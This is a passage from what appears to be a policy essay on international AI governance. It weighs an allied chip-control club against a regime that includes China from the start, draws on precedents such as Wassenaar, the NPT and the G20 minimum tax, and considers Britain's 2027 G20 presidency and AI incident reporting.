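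Allies would also bear costs that the US and China might overlook. A freeze on large training runs would reduce demand for the newest chips and cut the income of TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML. These companies' home governments would have some bargaining power, because inspectors would need access to the companies' factories to know how many chips exist. But a US–China deal would remove the usual alternative of turning to the other superpower.

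Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Their draft is most useful for showing what a regime would need if governments became much more frightened. Chip tracking is the part that would have to be ready beforehand.

### An allied club, or China from the start

An allied club can start sooner than an agreement that includes China, because its members already make the chips and it could rely on simpler location checks. Members could also share test results without giving them to their main rival. Russia's veto in Wassenaar shows that a country with a vote on controls can block those aimed at it.

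The case for a club is also stronger because Chinese companies own so few of the leading AI chips that a registry covering everyone else would cover most of the world's AI hardware.

The case for including China is that it could do a lot with the compute left outside an agreement. Huawei's planned output of 910C chips for 2026 is, on paper, more than four times what a training run the size of Grok 4 needs. If allies limited their own developers and China did not, they would give up business without removing the danger. They would also face Chinese retaliation, as they did over gallium and Nexperia. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that blocs raise costs for everyone. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making that argument, but it is right that many middle powers would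 rather not choose sides.

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States, the EU and more than 20 other countries in signing a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* cites this declaration and proposals for a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The declaration was not binding, so it is better evidence that the US and Chinese governments can agree on a description of the risks than that either would accept limits.

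Much of the disagreement comes from treating keeping American chips out of China and limiting dangerous training as one job. China can't sensibly be a member of a regime for the first, but a regime for the second can't succeed for long without China. Allies could build the registry and the location checks for the chip controls and open the same tools to China for the training limits, if they write the rules so that any country meeting published conditions can join. Admitting members by unanimous vote, as Wassenaar does, would probably keep China out.

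The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports admitting a rival later. China and France stayed out for more than two decades, until 1992, so a treaty can start without some major powers and gain them afterwards. But the treaty's chief sponsors were the main rivals of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither had to join a club the other had built against it. China would have to do that if it entered a regime that grew out of Pax Silica.

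### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain has said it wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to broker an international agreement on AI. It is well placed to try because it hosted the Bletchley summit, coordinates the network of AI testing institutes and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The G20 also brings the United States and China together, along with Japan, South Korea, India and the EU.

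The G20 works by consensus and includes Russia, its declarations aren't legally binding, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is a member. Any text that all members accepted would almost certainly have many countries promising little.

In October 2021, G20 leaders endorsed a 15% minimum tax on large companies, which more than 130 countries had negotiated through the OECD. The deal combined many members with a fairly substantial commitment. If one country taxes a company below the minimum rate, others can collect part of the difference, so a government gains little by staying out. In June 2025, however, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from key parts of the deal after Congress threatened a retaliatory tax. Britain will face the same problem in seeking an AI agreement, because the country whose companies would be most affected is also the one best able to obtain an exemption.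 A duty to report serious AI incidents would be easier to agree on than limits on computing, since the United States and China would both learn from the reports and neither would have to give up any chips.
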